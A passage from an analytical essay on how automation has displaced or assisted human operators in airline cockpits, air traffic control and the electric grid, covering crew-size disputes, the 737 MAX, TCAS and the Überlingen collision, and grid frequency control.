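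After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Komons calls the rule odd, since weight doesn't determine how hard pilots work and the lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes. The rule also didn't cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type in most of the accidents. The DC-6 had no engineer's station, so the engineer rode in a jump seat from which he could not reach the switches he was supposed to manage. The Board said he could still act as an extra pair of eyes. This is an early case of a regulator requiring a crew member without a clear idea of what he should do.

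The Board also let airlines choose between mechanics and pilots for the job, and rival unions fought over it. When jets arrived in the late 1950s, the main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), insisted that a qualified pilot fill every seat. American Airlines had promised the third seat to its mechanics, so to avoid a strike it added a fourth man, who had no meaningful duties. Other airlines did the same, and it took nearly six years and a presidential commission to return to three-man crews. ALPA cited safety, but the FAA's historian also points to fear of job losses, since one of the new jets could do the work of three DC-7s.

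In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began judging each design by its crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. The new rule permitted smaller crews, but airlines still had to win their pilots' agreement. Arbitrators kept a third pilot on United's 737s in 1970, and Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United flew the 737 with three-person crews until 1981. Pilots at the Alaskan airline Wien went on strike over the third crew member in 1977, and the airline did not get two-person crews until 1979.

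The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA objected, and on 5 March 1981 President Reagan gave a three-man task force 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly this aircraft and the next generation of jets. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, delivered on 2 July, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) noted that two-person jets were already common. In 1980 these jets made up about 24% of the scheduled US airline fleet and, because they flew shorter trips, about 42% of passenger departures. US airlines had no fatal accident that year in more than four million passenger flights.

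ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member gave an extra margin when the workload was high, helped watch for other aircraft in busy skies, and provided cover if a pilot fell ill. They also said that automatic systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that the FAA's tests counted physical tasks but ignored mental effort. For the most part, they did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. The manufacturers and airlines replied that reliable automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with too little to do gets bored and distracts the others. ALPA conceded that the third crew member might one day be unnecessary.

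The task force borrowed specialists from NASA and the air force, rode in dozens of cockpits, tried the 767's systems in a simulator and held ten days of hearings. Each side had brought accident studies that favoured its own position, so the task force made its own count. Of 230 accidents to US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980, it classed 74 as related to the crew.

| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
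| --- | --- | --- |
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews, but more per hour. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight of about 56 minutes for two-person crews (2.86 ÷ 3.09 = 0.93 hours) and 1.8 hours for three-person crews. The three-person crews' longer flights spread a similar risk over more hours, which is enough to reverse the order. Most accidents happen near airports, so the rate per departure is more meaningful. Only the gap in total accidents per departure was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the 747 accounted for most of it.

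Some of the evidence favoured the unions. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, although these reports were voluntary and usually did not record crew size. When three-person crews reported near misses that left time to react, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. But when accident investigators studied 12 approaches by three-person crews that ended in accidents, they found that the third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two.

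McLucas and colleagues concluded that a third crew member on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They took the same view of the designs for the 757, 767 and Airbus A310, subject to the usual certification tests. They found the safety records of two-person and three-person crews statistically indistinguishable, and the two-person record covered more than 14 years and 19 million departures. That was enough to reject a third crew member partly because the burden of proof fell on those who wanted one.

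The task force also noticed that pilots used to crews of three doubted that a crew of two was as safe, while pilots used to crews of two did not. If experience shapes opinion, opposition to a smaller crew should fade once airlines adopt it, and few people will then ask for the larger crew back.

ALPA's leaders accepted the verdict. Eastern Air Lines had agreed under union pressure to keep a third person on the 757, according to Key.Aero, but the aircraft entered service with a crew of two. Only Ansett, an Australian airline, flew the 767 with a flight engineer. A two-pilot version of the 747 followed in 1989, with 365 lights, gauges and switches, down from 971 in the previous model.

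Older aircraft mostly kept their flight engineers until the aircraft were retired. Iran Aseman Airlines seems to have flown the last scheduled passenger flight of a Boeing 727, a three-crew jet from the 1960s, in January 2019, more than fifty years after the FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots. The change was slow mainly because an airliner can fly for thirty years or more and converting a cockpit is expensive. FedEx did convert many of its DC-10 freighters for two pilots. No large airline appears to have converted a two-pilot cockpit for three. A modern cockpit has no engineer's panel, so a third person would be little better placed to help than the man in the DC-6's jump seat.

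### How much flying pilots still do

A 2016 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, cited an estimate that airline pilots use automation for about 90% of flight time. In a survey that the *New York Times* reported in 2015, Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight, and Airbus pilots said about half that.

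These percentages depend heavily on the length of the trip. If a pilot hand-flies for seven minutes, the autopilot flies 90% of a 70-minute flight and almost 99% of a ten-hour one. The percentages also measure time rather than decisions. While the autopilot is on, pilots still choose its targets, deal with controllers and decide whether to divert around a storm, and they can switch it off. On the completeness measure C, the flight deck scores 0.9 or more if every minute counts equally. If the pilots' decisions carry half the weight and machines make almost none of them, C cannot be much above 0.5.

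During long stretches of automatic flight, pilots can lose a skill they may suddenly need, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Air France flight 447 is the best-known example. On 1 June 2009 ice blocked the A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and neither he nor his colleague recognised the stall. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half later and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

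The evidence on which skills fade is more mixed than that accident suggests. *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) found that pilots' handling in a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. But *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation and found their basic control of the aircraft mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A study of 16 pilots is hardly conclusive, but the result fits the Air France crew, who needed above all to understand what the aircraft was doing. It also suggests that practising hand-flying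 won't be enough to keep pilots able to take over from the automation.

Regulators have responded mostly with advice and training. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice that year. The FAA also issued a binding rule in 2013 that required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, but gave them until 2019 to comply. The inspector general complained in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, the FAA could not easily tell whether its advice was working.

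### The 737 MAX, and who takes the blame

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down repeatedly without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

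On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, who could not hold the aircraft up. All 189 people aboard died. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 killed 157.

The pilots were on the loop in that they could have switched off the motor MCAS was using, but nobody had told the Lion Air crew that the system existed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

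The same Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before, and that crew switched off the motor and landed safely. According to Bloomberg, an off-duty pilot riding in the jump seat had worked out what to do. This is the kind of help ALPA had said a third person would give. But the incident can't settle the old argument over a third crew member, because the 1981 task force had found some cases where one prevented an accident and others where one seemed to contribute to it.

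Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had kept MCAS but reduced its authority. The revised system compared both sensors, acted only once for each event and never pushed harder than the pilot could pull. Comparing sensors can still fail. In 2014 two of the three airflow sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position, so the flight computers rejected the third, which was correct. The computers pushed the nose down, and the crew stopped them by shutting off part of the system.

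Legal responsibility has shifted to automation much less than control has. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces the history of American aviation accidents and lawsuits and finds that responsibility stayed with the pilot as control passed to automatic systems. In a 1949 case about a collision involving a military aircraft on autopilot, a federal court held that the people in charge of the aircraft still had to keep a constant lookout. This helps explain why pilots remain on the flight deck, since besides flying they can accept legal blame, which an autopilot can't.

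The 737 MAX only partly fits that pattern. Boeing at first pointed to what the crews should have done, but in January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution on a charge of conspiring to mislead the FAA about MCAS. The maker of an automatic system can therefore be held responsible, at least when investigators can show that the maker hid something.

### Could one pilot rest while the other flies?

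Manufacturers have been trying to reduce the crew again. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA in 2017 about flights with one pilot at the controls, and Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some of its aircraft by 2025, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Bosnian news article. A project with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific aimed to have long flights with mostly one pilot in the cockpit by 2025. This did not happen by then, so Airbus's forecast of faster delegation to automation was too early.

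The less radical of the two proposals keeps two pilots aboard but lets one sleep during the cruise. Long flights currently carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and the aim is to carry fewer. EASA commissioned research centres in the Netherlands and Germany to find out whether having one pilot at the controls during the cruise could be as safe as having two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025), Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be.

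Their project combined a review of earlier research with interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. The first experiment, in an A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking. The second, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and equipment failures. One pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control.

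A second pilot can, first of all, notice when the other one is ill. An earlier simulation study suggested that this takes about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as reliable as a colleague, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. A colleague can notice odd inputs or sweating and ask what is wrong. Software that watches for illogical inputs would be slow to detect a problem during a cruise, when even a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time.

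Accident records from small aircraft show what can happen when there is no second pilot to take over. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flights with only one pilot aboard, cites American figures for 1980 to 1989. Pilots on charter and similar flights became incapacitated 32 times, with 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airline flights it happened 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger of flying with one pilot somewhat, because an accident database is likely to miss lone pilots who felt ill but landed safely. But correcting for this seems unlikely to eliminate the difference.

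Sleep inertia was harder to measure. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. In the A320 experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and Rutten and colleagues warn that there were few participants. The A350 experiment required a woken pilot to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most crews found this difficult. Several pilots called it unrealistic, particularly for a captain who wakes to an emergency, a situation much like the one the captain of Air France 447 faced.

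Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one A350 test, a pilot dealing alone with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks, about as long as the proposed period alone.

This study could not show that solo cruising would be as safe as cruising with two pilots, nor did it prove that solo cruising would be more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so nobody could test whether those would work. The evidence on removing the flight engineer was also inconclusive in 1981, and the position was eliminated. But two-pilot jets had already made millions of flights by then, while solo cruising on large airliners has no such record.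 Because the question in this study was whether the smaller crew could match existing safety, the missing evidence counted against it.

Cost may also be a weaker motive than it appears. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to need new equipment, procedures and training. They saw no savings unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they did not expect regulators to do so.

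Going down to one pilot for the whole flight would be a much larger step. According to the companion study, if the only pilot collapses, the aircraft must be able to choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. An airliner safe enough for one pilot would therefore need to be able to fly almost entirely without one. Earlier crew cuts were easier because equipment took over a specialist's tasks and two pilots remained to check it and each other. It is therefore risky to assume that because crews shrank from five people to two, they must shrink to one and then none.

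### Recent steps in both directions

Some small aircraft can land themselves in an emergency. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020. Passengers can start it with a button, or it can start itself if it detects signs that the pilot can't fly. It then picks an airport, alerts air traffic control, lands and stops the engines. Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but Autoland switched itself on and announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The pilots let it continue, and it landed the plane near Denver.

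The pilots could have taken over, so the flight does not show how Autoland performs when nobody else can help. It also reversed the usual arrangement, because the system was the backup for the pilots. Autoland wrongly classed them as unable to fly, which was the safer error. A false alarm on a large airliner would matter more, because an unplanned landing disrupts hundreds of passengers and a lot of other traffic.

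More AI may be coming to the flight deck. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. Setting requirements for cockpit AI does not mean allowing it to replace a pilot, and no regulator appears to have approved solo cruising on large airliners.

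On 28 September, the same month, the FAA said it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets, and would withdraw those already in force. The exemptions date back to 1984, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). The jets are certified for two pilots, and the exemptions depended on special training. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete and falsified records, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA had already refused to extend, or had withdrawn, the exemptions of 13 of the 14 holders in one group.

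The FAA also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations designed for one. This suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft designed for two, but it doesn't measure what a second pilot adds, because both groups were flown by one. Restoring the second pilot will cost owners money, but it is easier than most reversals would be, because the second seat and its controls are still there and other pilots already know how to use them.

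## Air traffic control, where people still separate aircraft

An air traffic controller approves the route and altitude of every airline flight. The controller's main job is *separation*, keeping each aircraft at least a set distance from all the others. In high-altitude US airspace, the usual minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. In the 1980s the FAA planned to automate most of this job, but it never achieved this despite spending $2.6 billion on the wider programme. During the same period, US law made a system with a much narrower job compulsory, and its instructions now take priority over the controller's when a collision could be seconds away.

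### The controller's task

Two airliners flying toward each other close at about 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute, so a five-mile gap disappears in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore have to spot a conflict minutes ahead. They resolve it by radioing one of the pilots a *clearance*, an instruction or permission to fly a particular route or altitude, which the pilot reads back. Each controller handles a block of airspace called a sector and can talk to only one aircraft at a time. The sector can hold only as many aircraft as the controller can keep track of.

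To keep their work manageable, controllers follow standing procedures that keep streams of traffic apart even when no other aircraft is near. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis give examples in *The AERA Concept* (1981), a design document for the FAA. Until shortly before then, flights from New York to Washington were limited to 16,000 or 17,000 feet, well below the 24,000 to 26,000 feet that would have suited them, and burned 7 to 8% more fuel as a result. On one restricted airway in the Northeast, lifting the restriction would have produced a potential conflict only 1% of the time.

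### What the FAA planned

Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, or AERA, was meant to make such restrictions mostly unnecessary. As Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis describe it, the software would project every flight 10 to 30 minutes ahead and find the pairs that would come too close. It would work out the smallest change that kept them apart, send the new clearance to the aircraft and receive the acknowledgement. Controllers would manage the system and handle situations too complex for it. If a computer centre failed, neighbouring sites would transmit backup clearances stored in advance, and traffic would thin out until people could handle it.

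The FAA intended to introduce AERA in three phases. Gary Nelson worked on it as an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, the FAA's research contractor. He recalls in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024) that the third phase meant "an end to human sector controllers". Under the FAA's 1985 plan, the first phase would be working in 1993 and all three by 2000.

*Back To The Future*, by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, says the project was launched after the 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. The strike probably made automation more attractive, but the idea can't have come from it, because Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis dated their document 24 March and the controllers didn't walk out until August.

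AERA needed new computers, which the FAA planned to buy through the Advanced Automation System (AAS). This programme would replace the computers and workstations in control towers, in the facilities that handle traffic around airports, and in the centres that handle traffic between airports. In *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, put the cost at $3.2 billion. The expected benefits included lower operating costs, fuel savings, more productive controllers and the automation of many of their functions.

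### Refusal, technical failure or bad procurement?

The FAA gave IBM the contract in July 1988. It had decided not to simulate AERA's advanced functions first, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1988). In 1983, the FAA had estimated that the AAS would cost $2.5 billion and be finished in 1996. By late 1993, its estimate had risen to $5.9 billion, and an internal task force thought $6.9 billion more likely.

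Much of the difficulty came from the software. The FAA required key systems to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM's design for meeting this requirement was so complicated that by 1994 programmers had, on average, rewritten every line of code for the new en route workstations once. In March 1994, IBM had about 2,100 open trouble reports and considered roughly 800 of them serious enough to fix before formal testing.

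Requiring such extreme reliability makes more sense if people can't take over when the system fails. In NASA simulator experiments in the 1970s, automation let controllers handle more aircraft, but at high traffic levels they had considerable difficulty going back to manual methods. AERA was supposed to allow more traffic per controller, so its success would have weakened the manual fallback. For the replacement systems, the FAA later relaxed the requirement to five minutes of failure a year, a hundred times the original limit. The looser requirement was probably easier to accept because those systems left the decisions to controllers.

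In mid-1994 the FAA cancelled two of the programme's five parts, including the one meant to run the full AERA, and scaled back the new workstations. In March its administrator, David Hinson, had said that almost all of the $2.3 billion spent so far had produced useful hardware and software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Traffic System Update Costs Escalate*. Later audits contradicted him. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) put total spending at $2.6 billion, excluding FAA salaries, and the loss at about $1.5 billion, the same loss that GAO reported.

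The auditors mostly blamed management. Allen Li of GAO, testifying to Congress in *Advanced Automation System* (1994), said that the FAA and IBM had agreed to an overambitious plan, and that the FAA had supervised IBM's software work poorly and kept changing its requirements. For example, the FAA could not settle on a format for the electronic version of the paper strips controllers use to track flights. Li rejected the argument that underfunding or federal procurement rules had caused the trouble. The inspector general added that the FAA had tried to do research, development and production at once.

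These findings suggest that the project was technically hard and that the FAA procured it badly, with little sign that controllers refused it. Nelson says that automating the controllers' jobs was a sensitive subject, but he thinks MITRE had some success in persuading the controllers who advised on AERA 3 to accept a supervisory role. The system was never finished, so those controllers never had to decide whether to accept it, and the programme's failure doesn't show that software could not have separated aircraft safely.

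Congress also had a financial reason to doubt the programme. Nelson, who worked on the cost-benefit analysis, recalls that the programme would have saved the FAA no money and that the large benefits would have gone to airlines, through more direct flights. He says Congress cancelled it over its rising cost despite those benefits, whereas the inspector general describes a restructuring by the FAA. Nelson is writing from memory, thirty years later, about a project he wanted to continue. But his account suggests a difference from share trading, where firms that automated could keep much of the gain.

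The FAA's choices after 1994 look more like refusal. It bought simpler systems and did not revive the plan to replace sector controllers. It kept AERA's conflict prediction as a tool that warns controllers of likely conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead and leaves the solution to them. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a National Research Council expert panel, supported this division of work and recommended high levels of automation for gathering and presenting information and for helping controllers decide.

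### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device on board the aircraft that works independently of ground control. It sends radio queries to the *transponders* of nearby aircraft, devices that reply automatically, usually with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS works out the distance to each aircraft and how fast the gap is closing. It then estimates the time in seconds until the two are closest:

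τ = 3600 × r / v

Here r is the distance in nautical miles and v is the closing speed in knots. According to the FAA's introductory booklet on TCAS, pilots between 20,000 and 42,000 feet receive a *traffic advisory*, an alert to look for the other aircraft, when τ falls to 48 seconds. At 35 seconds they receive a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. For two jets closing at 900 knots, these times correspond to 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude, so it does not raise an alarm about an aircraft that will pass safely above or below.

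The formula fails when aircraft close slowly. An aircraft gaining on another at 30 knots would be only 0.3 miles away when τ reached 35 seconds. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 miles for resolution advisories at these altitudes.

Two aircraft that both have TCAS must not dodge in the same direction. The first to detect the threat chooses up or down and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft whose transponder has the higher permanent identifying number then reverses its choice. This exchange needs no controller, and the pilots don't have to speak to each other.

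TCAS took decades to develop. The search for a last-resort system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s several designs worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would produce too many false alarms near busy airports. These designs also protected an aircraft only from others carrying the same equipment. A later design removed that limit by using the transponders that airliners and many small aircraft already had. The FAA increased its work on this design after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, and chose it as the basis of TCAS in 1981.

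Piedmont Airlines tested a prototype of the collision-avoidance system TCAS on passenger flights in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots. In 1987 it let pilots act on an improved version. Congress responded to the 1986 collision of a DC-9 and a private aircraft over Cerritos, California, with a law requiring TCAS. The FAA's 1989 regulation covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats and set a deadline of 1991, which Congress extended to the end of 1993. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few new ones.

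### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 taking children on holiday to Spain and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was handling both flights from Zurich, where one controller was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance had put the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

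The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

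Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. By impact, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, as the controller wanted, so the Boeing would have passed well above it had it stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the gap would have been even larger. The danger arose because the controller and TCAS each issued instructions without information about the other's. The controller gave his first order before the TCAS advisory and didn't know that there had been one, so Nelson's description of the apparent cause as a controller overriding TCAS is misleading.

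The German investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS advisory. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller as a more important safeguard than TCAS. Similar confusion had almost caused a much larger disaster over Japan in January 2001, when one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS and two airliners with 677 people aboard narrowly missed each other.

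In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction. According to the FAA's summary, US guidance allows exceptions when the manoeuvre would be unsafe or the crew can clearly see the other aircraft and avoid it. Once pilots report that they are responding to an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is not responsible for that aircraft's separation until the manoeuvre is over.

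Pilots still have to be willing and able to comply. The FAA found that pilots ignored most of the advisories that told them to reverse a climb or descent, so designers made such advisories less common. Some pilots moved the wrong way when they heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", so designers changed the words to "Level off, level off".

### Seconds and minutes

Controllers choose how to separate aircraft until the last half-minute before a potential collision, when TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, chooses the manoeuvre. The pilot usually flies it by hand, so a human is formally in the loop, but TCAS is designed for a response within five seconds and the rules give the pilot little discretion. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

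Reaction time is one reason for this split. Another is that predicting an aircraft's path over a shorter time takes much less information. Over 35 seconds, TCAS can usually assume that an aircraft will continue on its present path. Over ten minutes, the pilot may turn, level off or ask to avoid a storm, and a system that had only the present path to work from would produce many false alarms. AERA would have used flight plans and weather forecasts to predict that far ahead. Controllers can also ask pilots what they intend to do.

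Even when a collision may be less than half a minute away, TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, because an aircraft ordered to descend could hit the ground. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's pilots had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but they were too low for TCAS to issue a resolution advisory with instructions for avoiding the helicopter.

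### Where AI stands

The US government announced a modernisation programme in May 2025, after the Washington collision and a radar and radio failure that disrupted flights at Newark. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July, and in December the FAA chose the contractor Peraton to manage the work, aiming to finish by the end of 2028. The programme replaces radars, radios, telephone switches and data links. It also includes a single software platform for the en route centres and the facilities around airports, which was one of the aims of the AAS. The plan mainly provides new equipment for controllers and does not give AI the job of separating aircraft.

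The FAA's recent record suggests caution about the date. AIN's *GAO* (2023), a trade-press report on an audit of the previous modernisation programme, says the FAA installed digital messaging in control towers ahead of schedule but missed its September 2021 deadline for all 20 en route centres. Such messaging would make it much easier for software to send clearances.

IFATCA describes a proposal to introduce machine learning that would first suggest solutions to controllers and later resolve conflicts by itself. The best-known research on the second step is Project Bluebird, which began in 2021 as a collaboration between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en route control over the UK. The researchers have built a detailed computer model, or *digital twin*, of part of UK airspace, in which AI agents practise issuing clearances. They have also tested agents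 on simulator exercises based on those for trainee controllers, with human instructors judging the results.

The project's planned live trials are *shadow trials*, in which an agent would receive data on real traffic but could not send instructions to aircraft. Piedmont tested TCAS in much the same way in 1982, eleven years before the final US deadline for installing it. A shadow trial can show whether an agent's clearances would have been sensible when it issued them, but it can't fully show what would have happened next, because the aircraft keep following the human controller's instructions.

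## The electric grid, where machines act in seconds and operators plan in minutes

Like air traffic control, the electric grid divides control by time, with machines acting when only seconds are left and people handling what can wait several minutes. But some of the grid's automation is over a century old, and a modern grid couldn't run without it. People never did the fastest jobs by hand, so those jobs are weak precedents for giving a human task to a machine. Operators did once adjust generators and cut off customers' power themselves, and how they gave up that work is more informative.

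### Five layers of control

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at that moment. Most generators on the same grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's *frequency*, normally 60 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the generators' momentum, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus raises it. Very low frequency can damage turbines, so power stations disconnect when it falls too far, which makes the shortage worse.

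Several layers of control prevent this, and they differ mainly in how quickly they act.

| Control | Time to act | In use from | What came before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective relays | Usually under a second | Early 1900s | Fuses |
| Generator governors | Under a second to several seconds | 1880s, in the first power stations | Nothing, since steam engines already had governors |
| Automatic load shedding | Under a second to several seconds | Widely after 1965 | Operators cutting off customers |
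| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Late 1920s, spreading over the following decades | Operators adjusting generators by hand |
| Dispatch and remote switching by operators | Minutes to hours | 1960s, for computer-based systems | Telephone calls to staff on site |

A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage on a line or machine and opens a circuit breaker if the readings suggest a fault, such as a branch touching a wire. Reactors and chemical plants have other protection systems that shut them down. A short circuit can wreck equipment within seconds, so operators could never usefully do this job by hand.

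The governor, the device that holds a generator's speed steady, is older than the electric grid. James Watt fitted one to a steam engine in 1788, almost a century before Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York. Each of the station's governors worked well alone, but when Edison first ran two engines together in 1882, their governors kept overcorrecting for each other, and the engines sped up and slowed down in turn.

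NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares a governor to a car's cruise control. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the continent's reliability standards.) At a typical setting, a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz, would change a generator's output by its full capacity. A fall of 0.1 Hz therefore draws about 20 megawatts (MW) more from a 600 MW generator (0.1 ÷ 3 × 600), if it has that much in reserve. Governors stop the fall but don't bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

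If the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers that engineers have chosen in advance, which is called *load shedding*. Operators used to make this decision themselves. American utilities widely adopted automatic load shedding after a blackout in November 1965 cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. They still relied on operators to act before the frequency fell. In July 1977 lightning knocked out lines supplying New York City, and the state's power pool repeatedly told the operator at the city's utility to cut off some customers. He put it off, and when he finally tried, his console failed to disconnect anyone. About an hour after the first strike, almost the whole city lost power.

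His hesitation is understandable, because he would have had to black out part of the city to prevent a larger blackout that might not have happened. Load shedding seems to have been automated partly because machines are fast and partly because engineers can make the painful choice beforehand.

*Automatic generation control* (AGC) brings the frequency back to normal. In the 1920s an operator at one large station could do this by watching a frequency meter and changing the station's output. The job became harder when neighbouring companies connected their grids, because operators couldn't tell from a low frequency whose generation was short. Automatic controllers spread as these connections grew.

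AGC depends on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from remote equipment and sends it commands. Most SCADA systems collect readings every two to six seconds. Operators also use SCADA to switch lines in and out of service. In regions with electricity markets, software now chooses most generators' output, which operators used to set one generator at a time. It works out the cheapest workable combination about every five minutes, and operators can override it. Operators also schedule maintenance, keep generation in reserve, and decide what to do in conditions nobody planned for.

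### How AGC finds the area that is short

The two largest North American grids each contain many *balancing authorities*, organisations that match supply to demand in their own area. Each needs to know how much of any imbalance it should correct. It calculates this as its *area control error* (ACE), in megawatts:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

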